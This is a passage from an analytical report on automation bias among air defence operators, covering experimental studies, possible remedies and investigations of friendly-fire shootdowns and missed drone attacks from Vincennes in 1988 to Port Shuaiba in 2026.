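Students who used the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. Whether a detector would also help a crew at a base depends on how many drones it misses. Suppose a crew with no detector would spot 80 of 100 drones. If a detector detects 95 and the crew notices the other five at the students' rate of 59 per cent, the total rises to about 98. If the detector misses half the drones, as some thermal detectors did on unfamiliar footage, the total is about 80, the same as without a detector.

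A crew that knew its detector was that poor would probably watch more carefully. Students who thought the aid gave more bad directions made fewer errors. But a crew can't easily find out which drones its detector has missed, particularly if most of them flew past without attacking.

Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from this kind of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. This may be because they had spent years with equipment that nearly always worked. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes how such an error could happen on an airliner if a weather monitor misses a sudden downdraught and the crew notices only when the aircraft is already losing height.

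### Losing track of what the system is doing

An operator can be awake and still not understand the situation. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who watches a machine work may still perceive what is there but lose the understanding and anticipation. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, students used an expert system for navigation decisions until it broke down. Those who had let it decide for them understood the situation less well and took longer to decide by themselves. The task was not military, but a Patriot crew that has to take over from automatic mode during a raid faces the same difficulty with much less time to recover.

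Simple behaviour makes a machine easier to follow. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give the example of an F-16 system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up, so the pilot knows what it will do. An air defence system running 30 doctrine statements is much harder to predict. Its operator may know that it is in automatic mode without knowing whether it will fire at a particular track.

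### Accepting a wrong label

An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it. In Skitka's study, the aid gave students six directions that the gauges or map showed to be wrong. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

People do this for several reasons. Some don't look at the other evidence, some look but give it too little weight, and others look straight at it without taking it in. The last of these is also a problem for investigators, because a record that an operator opened the camera picture doesn't prove that the operator noticed the helicopter in it.

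Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, has looked for the same behaviour in military tasks done under time pressure. Early tests of a display for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight suggested that people might rely on it too much, and that more automation did not necessarily improve their performance. For *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell then tested 12 people, a mix of students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel. After up to two hours of training, each supervised four simulated attack drones in two half-hour sessions.

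At the highest level of automation, the drones armed and fired by themselves when they met preset rules of engagement, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Cummings and Mitchell report evidence of automation bias among operators with this veto. Twelve participants are too few to show how often a base crew would make the same mistake, and these drones were attacking planned targets, not defending against unknown ones. But the 30-second veto resembles what an officer with a missile battery might have, and it did not ensure that operators checked what the drones were about to do.

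Much larger experiments have tested whether people can tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones when they receive advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of partly obscured aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

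People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With other factors held constant, the chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, a one-day course might make a new operator more likely to defer to the machine, though the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

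Participants who changed an answer may have been right to do so, because the advice was often correct. They also averaged 53 per cent in practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who scored 77 per cent in practice. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These figures include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed it, according to the paper's statistical model.

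The researchers suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but they could not test that. The surveys took place three years apart, the public came from nine countries, and the cadets had a career interest in doing well. The cadets were also not an air defence crew, had nothing at stake in the study except a few course points for taking part, and had not been up all night.

Much of the gap between 8 per cent for the cadets and 65 per cent for Skitka's students probably comes from the design of the tasks. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the students received the advice first, while busy with a joystick. Most air defence consoles resemble the students' task, because the operator sees the label at the same time as the track.

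These rates add human error to the earlier comparison of individual approval with automatic fire, which assumed that a person who checks a track is never wrong. On the quiet night in that example, 100 friendly aircraft caused one false flag and automatic fire destroyed 0.7 of an aircraft, on average. If the person accepted 8 per cent of false flags, about 0.06 of an aircraft would be lost with individual approval. If they accepted 65 per cent, about 0.46 would be lost, and approval would remove only a third of the risk. A real crew could do better or worse than either group, but the benefit of individual approval clearly depends on how the person works.

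### Disbelieving a correct warning

Operators can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. Hobbs and Li note that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust in it when it makes a mistake. One pilot interviewed about a ground-collision system said a single error would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Too many false alarms can have the same result, particularly in quiet periods, when most alerts are false.

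The designers of the F-16 system dealt with this by making it act later than a pilot would, so that it seldom interferes with a pilot who is already pulling up. The system has been in service since 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. A base defence can't fully copy this approach. It could delay an alert until it has more evidence, but every second of delay leaves the operator less time to decide.

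It is hard to tell how much distrust the cadet experiment shows. The paper reports that cadets and the public alike rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials in which, according to the researchers, the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the paper counts 516 such trials for cadets, which is nearly every trial in which they received AI advice on the easier pictures (236 cadets saw five each, with advice on about 44 per cent, or roughly 519 trials). The count therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

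Better evidence comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions about patients and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An air defence operator could easily make the second mistake when judging the same blurred image as the classifier.

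Background information about the patients did improve the radiologists' performance. Radiologists have far more time than an air defence crew and do not work under fire, but the finding supports putting the day's flight plans and expected returns on the operator's screen, which bases can do cheaply. This information is useful because the classifier doesn't have it.

### When the raid begins

Lack of time during a raid makes all of these problems worse. An operator who has time to check only six of 20 drones also has to choose which six. Some of the operators Cummings and Mitchell studied also had more to do than they could manage, and settled into two different ways of coping, with varying success.

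Helpful suggestions can also take up attention. When the software in that experiment recommended changes to the drones' schedule, operators became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule. An air defence officer could make the same mistake with a list of proposed weapons, improving the match between interceptors and drones without noticing a helicopter at number seven on the list.

People also tend to turn to software more when they are short of time, as they did in a simulated missile-planning task. This is reasonable when the software is good, but it can make them less willing to admit doubt. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment by researchers at three French and Italian universities. When AI advice was available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per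 cent, and confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. Paying people for correct answers barely helped. The participants were civilians who trusted wrong answers, so the size of the effect would not carry over to a reliable system. The drop in "I don't know" answers is still worrying for air defence, where "unknown" is often the correct label for a track.

One response is to reserve people for the doubtful cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. They calculate that the best policy is to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This supports the earlier suggestion that a defence refer only doubtful tracks to a person. But a mistaken fact-check is far less serious than shooting down an airliner, so a base should also refer any track that could be an airliner, however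 confident the classifier is.

The US Navy has done the most sustained research on trained crews in this situation. It set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Researchers studied naval officers and had teams of them work through simulated air threats in which they had to attend to ambiguous aircraft, radio traffic and other ships at the same time.

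Researchers found that experienced officers seldom list and compare their options. An officer usually recognises a familiar pattern, such as an attack run, and acts on it. If the evidence doesn't fit, the officer tries to build a story that explains it. This is fast and mostly works, but an officer who has settled on the story of an attack can explain away contrary evidence, for example by deciding that a climbing aircraft is gaining height to dive. The officer may also take the story from a classifier's label before looking at anything else.

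TADMUS tested naval teams on a task close to the one they do at sea, so its results apply to ships better than those of any of the student experiments. Its main weaknesses are that it tested few teams and that they faced no real danger. It also dates from the 1990s, before crews had to deal with swarms of cheap drones.

### Remedies

Researchers have tested some of the usual remedies, though mostly not on air defence crews.

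| Remedy | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Show the evidence for and against a label | Better awareness of important tracks | Naval officers in simulators |
| Show sensor faults and uncertainty | Indirect support only | Cadets, and a small mixed group |
| Limit the tracks per person | No direct test | – |
| Add a second person | No measurable benefit | Students |
| Train a team to share information | Better teamwork and performance | Naval officers in simulators |
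| Tell operators to verify, or prompt them | No measurable benefit | Students |
| Teach operators about automation bias | Fewer wrong directions followed, no fewer events missed | Students |
| Rehearse vetoes | No direct test | – |
| Rotate watches | Prevented the fall in vigilance | Volunteers at a simple monitoring task |

The TADMUS researchers built a display that listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, so that an officer who suspected an attack also saw the evidence against one. In simulator tests, command teams with the display picked out important tracks earlier, spent less time asking one another to clarify the picture, and took more defensive actions against real threats. This is good evidence that the display helps teams avoid missing attacks, but a base would want separate evidence on whether it stops people from firing at airliners.

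*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people check for themselves work best. "Drone, because it has propellers" doesn't help an operator rule out a light aircraft, which may also have propellers. A more useful display would show that the track is on the helicopter route and that the object hasn't yet appeared on camera.

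The case for showing operators sensor faults is strong but mostly indirect. If a base's own IFF equipment fails, a console that shows "no reply" beside each track makes every friendly aircraft look suspicious. If the console shows "IFF not working" instead, the operator knows to ignore the missing replies. Cummings and Mitchell found that, without a visual display of uncertainty, operators tended to treat all probabilities alike. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the matched members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' result suggests that trained people can use reliability information if they get it.

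In the earlier example, checking all 20 slow drones would take four operators, but checking 20 fast ones would take 20, more than any battery will have. A limit on tracks per person is therefore practical only against slower attacks, and a base would have to time its own operators before setting the limit.

A second person helps less than would be expected if two people missed events independently. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, a pair would miss about 10 per cent. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, and a sample of this size would probably have revealed a gap as large as that between 31 and 10 per cent.

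The partners in Skitka's experiment may have relied on each other, or made the same mistakes because they were watching the same screen. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment is a fair test of adding a busy colleague but a weak test of giving somebody a separate job. A crew could sensibly have one person follow friendly flights, using the tower's radio and the list of returning patrols, while another handles the weapons, although Skitka didn't test this arrangement.

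TADMUS researchers trained naval teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it and had leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. These teams did better in simulated air defence than teams without the training. A base could teach the same habits without buying equipment, but a summary takes several seconds, so it would have to be very short during a mortar attack.

**Training.** Skitka's second experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Students told that they could check the aid's directions followed, on average, 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those taught about errors of omission and commission followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the instructions reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Adding the word "verify" to every direction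 had no effect either, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a prompt that appears every time.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards that require operators to show they understand a system's limits before using it, though CSET has not tested these standards. The paper also notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so qualifying operators does not remove the need to fix a misleading display.

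Rehearsing vetoes is probably the most promising remedy that has not been tested directly. Operators of a good system rarely see it make a mistake, and a 2016 review found that people make more automation errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Laboratory work suggests that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than a long run of successes does. Instructors could insert a friendly helicopter falsely labelled "drone" into a simulated raid and see whether the operator stops the shot. Airport screeners get similar practice when their machines add images of weapons to scans of real luggage. On a base, the exercise should be run on a simulator or with the launchers disabled, because a false track on a live system could cause the accident the exercise is meant to prevent.

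The rehearsal should include physically stopping the weapon. In the earlier example, the interceptor flies for 5 seconds. An officer who needs 2 seconds to recognise the mistake, 3 to find the track and 1 to give the order will be too late. Practice or a better-placed control might save the one or two seconds needed. Crews should also rehearse letting correct shots go ahead, since people who expect a trick in every exercise may learn to veto too often.

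Mackworth found that vigilance didn't decline when volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. An air defence watch is more varied than the clock-watching task he used, so half an hour may not be the right interval for a console. Each change of operator also creates a risk, because the person leaving may forget to mention that a patrol is due back. A written handover and a few minutes of overlap would reduce that risk. Alternating every half hour would need two trained people for each seat, which a small outpost may not have.

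## Investigating wrongful engagements and missed attacks

A crew that has practised vetoing engagements can still fire on friendly forces or miss an attacker. Investigators then have to establish which firing mode the crew was using, what the sensors showed, what the crew believed, how long it had to decide and what the rules of engagement allowed. The answers determine what needs fixing. If a friendly jet's transponder failed, the equipment needs repair, but if the crew ignored a working transponder, the changes are needed in the control room.

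### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system kept a second-by-second record of the data in its computers. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared that record with the crew's memories in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

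The captain, Will Rogers, asked the task force commander to approve the engagement. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers then turned the firing key himself, so Aegis did not fire automatically. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was in an automatic mode, but the crew had also set it to "hold fire".

The computers had recorded an ordinary airliner, while people in the control room described something quite different.

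| | What the computers recorded | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A civil code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Falling in the last half-minute |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots, in the ship's later report |
| Route | Inside an airway 20 nautical miles wide, about 3 miles from its centre | Away from the centre line that airliners usually followed |

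The false military code came from a separate IFF display. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters, but the area the display monitored stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, and the day's atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the control room accepted this.

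The mistake about height is harder to explain. A sailor who monitored the air picture began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's console should have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to Rogers without checking his own console. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not display height. Several people later remembered seeing 7,800 feet, a height that the falling airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit.

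Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor, under stress, had unconsciously made the data fit an expected attack, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also considered the simpler possibility that the sailor read out the shrinking distance and others mistook it for height.

Some people suspected the aircraft was an airliner. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Aboard the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, two operators thought it was a regular pilgrim flight. They said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told.

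The airliner was on the cruiser's radar for about seven minutes. Rogers knew of it as a possible threat for 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. During that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

The crew sent repeated radio warnings and took the silence as a sign of hostile intent. Some of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the civil distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

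Recent experience would have made the silence seem more suspicious than it was. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Ships seldom challenged airliners, so these figures are a poor guide to how common airliners were. More than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through just one of the region's control centres.

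The public version of the report omits most of the rules of engagement, but the part it includes says that a captain's main responsibility was to defend the ship against an attack or the threat of an imminent one. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, revised rules had stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty found that Rogers had followed the rules and recommended no change to them.

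Fogarty also found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, censured the air defence officer for passing on the false report that the aircraft was descending, which Crist thought might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the censure and doubted that one correct report would have changed the decision to fire. Crist's view seems more convincing, because Fogarty called height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

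The investigation found that Aegis worked as designed, but the design could still have contributed to the shootdown. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. The official account was also incomplete in at least one respect. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters, although its crew had told the airliner in warnings that the ship was in international waters.

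### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the Vincennes, the computers had the right data, but people misread or ignored it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, Patriot software misidentified aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes another case, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the pilot bombed a radar in response.

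The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and launched a missile in self-defence. The ministry describes the battery as operating autonomously, by which it means that the crew made the decision to fire without the battery's usual links to headquarters.

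The radar tracked the Tornado correctly, and the jet's path matched the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. That definition was very broad because it covered many types of missile from around the world, and it probably contributed more to the wrongful engagement than any fault in the radar. The inquiry thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

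Several protections for friendly aircraft also failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The crew could follow the procedures for aircraft without working IFF only if they knew about the fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not receive the wider air picture.

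The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it could not have answered the second type of query either, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft. A better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped more. The inquiry thought it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

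Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than on false alarms or Iraq's particular weapons.

Both countries accepted that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also listed the rules as a contributory factor, because they did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The British finding is more useful for preventing another shootdown, since a crew that follows the same rules with the same software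 could make the same mistake.

On 2 April, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, one of the victims identified in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Scharre describes the engagement in *Army of None*. Interference between Patriot radars had apparently produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby as a precaution, so they could not fire. A commander ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Once they did, the system fired by itself, and the missiles hit White's F/A-18.

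According to that account, the crew believed a ballistic missile was coming and had very little time, but nobody deliberately chose to fire. A false detection of a ballistic missile is particularly dangerous because the rules of engagement usually let crews treat such a missile as hostile on its path alone. Keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution preserved a human decision only if everyone understood that making them ready meant permitting them to fire.

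The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. SpaceNews reports that the board thought the system had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a bigger role in choosing targets. The board also criticised the equipment for identifying aircraft and the lack of a way to combine Patriot's data with that from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it.

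In Scharre's account, giving people a larger role would have helped more in the F/A-18 shootdown than in the Tornado one. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already hold fire but had no good reason to doubt the system's label for the aircraft.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, focused on that problem. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that the general commanding the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for a study of human performance in the shootdowns, alongside the official investigation. Hawley did the study and returned to the subject in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017).

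Hawley argues that automation turned Patriot operators into supervisors, but the Army did not train them for that job. They learned drills and to trust the computer. Testing before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught crews to watch for it. Because approval by an untrained person achieves little, Hawley wants operators to learn how the system makes its classifications and when these tend to be wrong, and to have enough time in the job to do so.

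An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), supports part of this. It said that officers directing Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

It is harder to show that better training would have prevented either shootdown. An expert with one minute, no IFF reply and no wider air picture might also have fired at the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, a crew needed a clear understanding of what the launchers would do in automatic mode more than a deep knowledge of classification. Hawley's argument is therefore better at explaining why crews seldom questioned Patriot than at showing that an expert crew would have saved these aircraft.

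### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iran's aircraft accident investigators published their final report in 2021.

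According to the Iranian account, an operator fired from a mobile Tor-M1 launcher. The crew had not realigned its radar properly after moving it, so the bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's international airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be approaching the capital from the south-west. The operator took it for a cruise missile.

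A Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had about ten seconds to decide. The rules required permission from a command centre to fire, but the operator's message did not get through, and the operator fired anyway. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

The operator needed permission to fire, but the launcher could fire without it. Iran could have fitted a lock that only the command centre could release. The lock would have saved the airliner, but it would also have left the launcher unable to fire at a real cruise missile while communications were down.

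Iran's investigators blamed the alignment error and the unauthorised launch. Their explanation is consistent with the launcher's inaccurate radar picture, but Iran was investigating its own armed forces and outsiders could not check much of the evidence. A Canadian forensic team reported in 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It held senior Iranian authorities responsible as well, partly because they had left the airspace open to airliners while their air defences were on high alert. Closing the airspace would have protected Flight 752 despite the misaligned radar and the operator's mistakes.

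### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Published accounts do not give the ship's firing mode, but the investigators treated the engagement as the captain's decision.

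The ship lacked much of the information that would have identified the jets. Its IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had limited its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A Navy radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

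The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing, so they had no reason to disregard the lack of replies from the two jets. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and labelled the jets "unknown". Yemen's Houthi forces had just sent drones and missiles towards the strike group, and the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Air Force Times gives a timeline of the attempts to correct the mistake, but not of the captain's decision. At 11.25 pm, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where a missile was supposed to be. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the strike group's battle watch captain ordered the ship to cease or hold fire.

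Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26. To prevent the second launch, an order would have had to arrive within about a minute of the first, and probably sooner. For the second crew, the time available was therefore much shorter than the five-minute delay suggests. The War Zone also reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The published accounts contain little about the rules of engagement. Investigators judged the captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him and found it wrong and "neither responsible nor prudent". They accepted that his equipment and crew had serious problems, but found that he could have understood these problems and reduced the risk. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

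Fogarty had used a more lenient standard, judging Rogers mostly by what the Vincennes crew had told him. Rogers might have fared worse under the standard that investigators applied to Gettysburg, because a console in the same room showed the airliner's true height. The stricter standard gives captains a good reason to check before a raid that their IFF works. It could be unfair to a captain whose crew concealed a fault, but Gettysburg's IFF trouble had gone on for weeks.

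The Navy also blamed other people and the way it had prepared the ships. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. Gettysburg had operated with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The commander of US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited training.

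A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other types of ship, and that the service was fixing the software. Replacing the captain of Gettysburg could have improved the watch on that ship, but it would not have fixed the software on others. Another officer said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

The loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 probably provides little evidence about automated ground defences. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) refers to a "Kuwaiti friendly fire incident", and later reporting blamed a Kuwaiti pilot.

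### Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba

Missed attacks are harder to investigate than wrongful engagements. When a crew shoots at the wrong aircraft, investigators can examine the track and launch time, but a drone that nobody detected may leave no record until it explodes.

On 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, a small US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, and killed three soldiers. Officials soon told reporters that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. Another early explanation was that the attacking drone had flown too low for the outpost's sensors to detect.

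The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the crew had a track and mistook it for a friendly drone, better launch reports and a stricter timetable for returning drones might have helped. If the crew had no track, the outpost needed better sensors, and it would not have mattered whether the rules allowed automatic fire. The claim that the crew mistook the drone for a friendly one came from unnamed officials in the first days after the attack, so it is too weak to count as evidence of a supervisor's mistake.

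The Army reached a clearer conclusion about Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait where an Iranian drone hit a US command post on 1 March 2026 and killed six soldiers. Sensors did not detect the drone, and no alarm sounded, according to an Associated Press account in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Once the sensors had missed the drone, no choice of firing mode or rules of engagement could have stopped it, because there was no track for a person to identify or an automatic system to shoot at.

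However, human decisions had affected how many soldiers were in danger. The troops had been in bunkers since 7 am. At about 9.38, the all-clear came over a loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and other protective gear. The drone arrived about 20 minutes later.

Whoever gave the all-clear may have seen no sign of a drone on the screen. An official quoted in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) said the weapon was a jet-powered Shahed. If it flew at 140 metres a second, it was about 170 kilometres away when the all-clear sounded. By the radar-horizon formula given earlier, an antenna at 20 metres can detect a drone flying at 50 metres from no more than about 47 kilometres away. An all-clear based on that radar could not rule out a drone arriving 20 minutes later.

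The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths and injuries, and recommended no disciplinary action. It said all US bases in Kuwait had several layers of defence against missiles and drones. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics for the region, told investigators that the unit had rehearsed for air attacks. He also said the building had protective walls around it and there were enough bunkers for everyone.

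Some soldiers gave a very different account. One told the investigators that the command post was a trailer, that the bunker had no doors and that there was no air defence "that I was aware of". Officers told the Associated Press that commanders had gone ahead with the site knowing that it lacked drone defences and was increasingly likely to be attacked. The agency had earlier reported that the port's only US air defence was a Patriot near another base, and that the Patriot was poorly suited to shooting down drones.

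International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* cites a report that the unit had asked for more drone protection in the week before the attack but never received it. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, one of the wounded, alleges in a complaint that a commanding general dismissed at least three warnings about drones. He wants an investigation by someone outside the Army.

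The port may have had defences that some soldiers did not know about. Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait* cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry found several anti-drone systems there. But the presence of systems that could not detect the drone does not show that the Army made every effort. The more relevant questions are what those systems could detect, who knew their limits, and why the extra protection never arrived. These questions are difficult to settle because the Army has blanked out more than 50 pages of its nearly 400-page report.

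The lack of recommended discipline does not settle the soldiers' allegations either. An official told the Associated Press that the investigation was meant to establish the facts of the attack, and that examining wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry. The allegations are unproven, but the Army has not shown that they are wrong.

### What the cases have in common and what they leave out

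The table gives the main causes that investigators or other published accounts identify. The entries for the 2003 F/A-18 follow Scharre's account.

| Case | Who or what fired | Cause of the mistaken or missing picture | Why nobody corrected it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | A military IFF reply from elsewhere, then false reports of descent | The air defence officer did not check the height |
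| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew | Failed IFF and an overly broad missile definition | The crew had no wider air picture and had learned to trust the system |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot in automatic mode | A false missile track | Making the launchers ready allowed the system to fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator | A misaligned radar | The message to the command centre did not get through |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship, on the captain's decision | Failing IFF and a poor shared air picture | The crew did not know about the IFF failure, and orders to stop came too late |
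| Tower 22, 2024 | Nobody stopped the drone | Early accounts disagree | Depends on whether the crew had a track |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Nobody stopped the drone | No sensor detected it | There was nothing on the screen to correct |

Every wrongful engagement in the table began with bad information about what an aircraft was or where it was going. Checking the screen again would have helped on the Vincennes, because the correct height was available. It would have helped the operator near Tehran much less, because the radar showed the airliner in the wrong place. That operator needed a second source, such as the airport's control tower.

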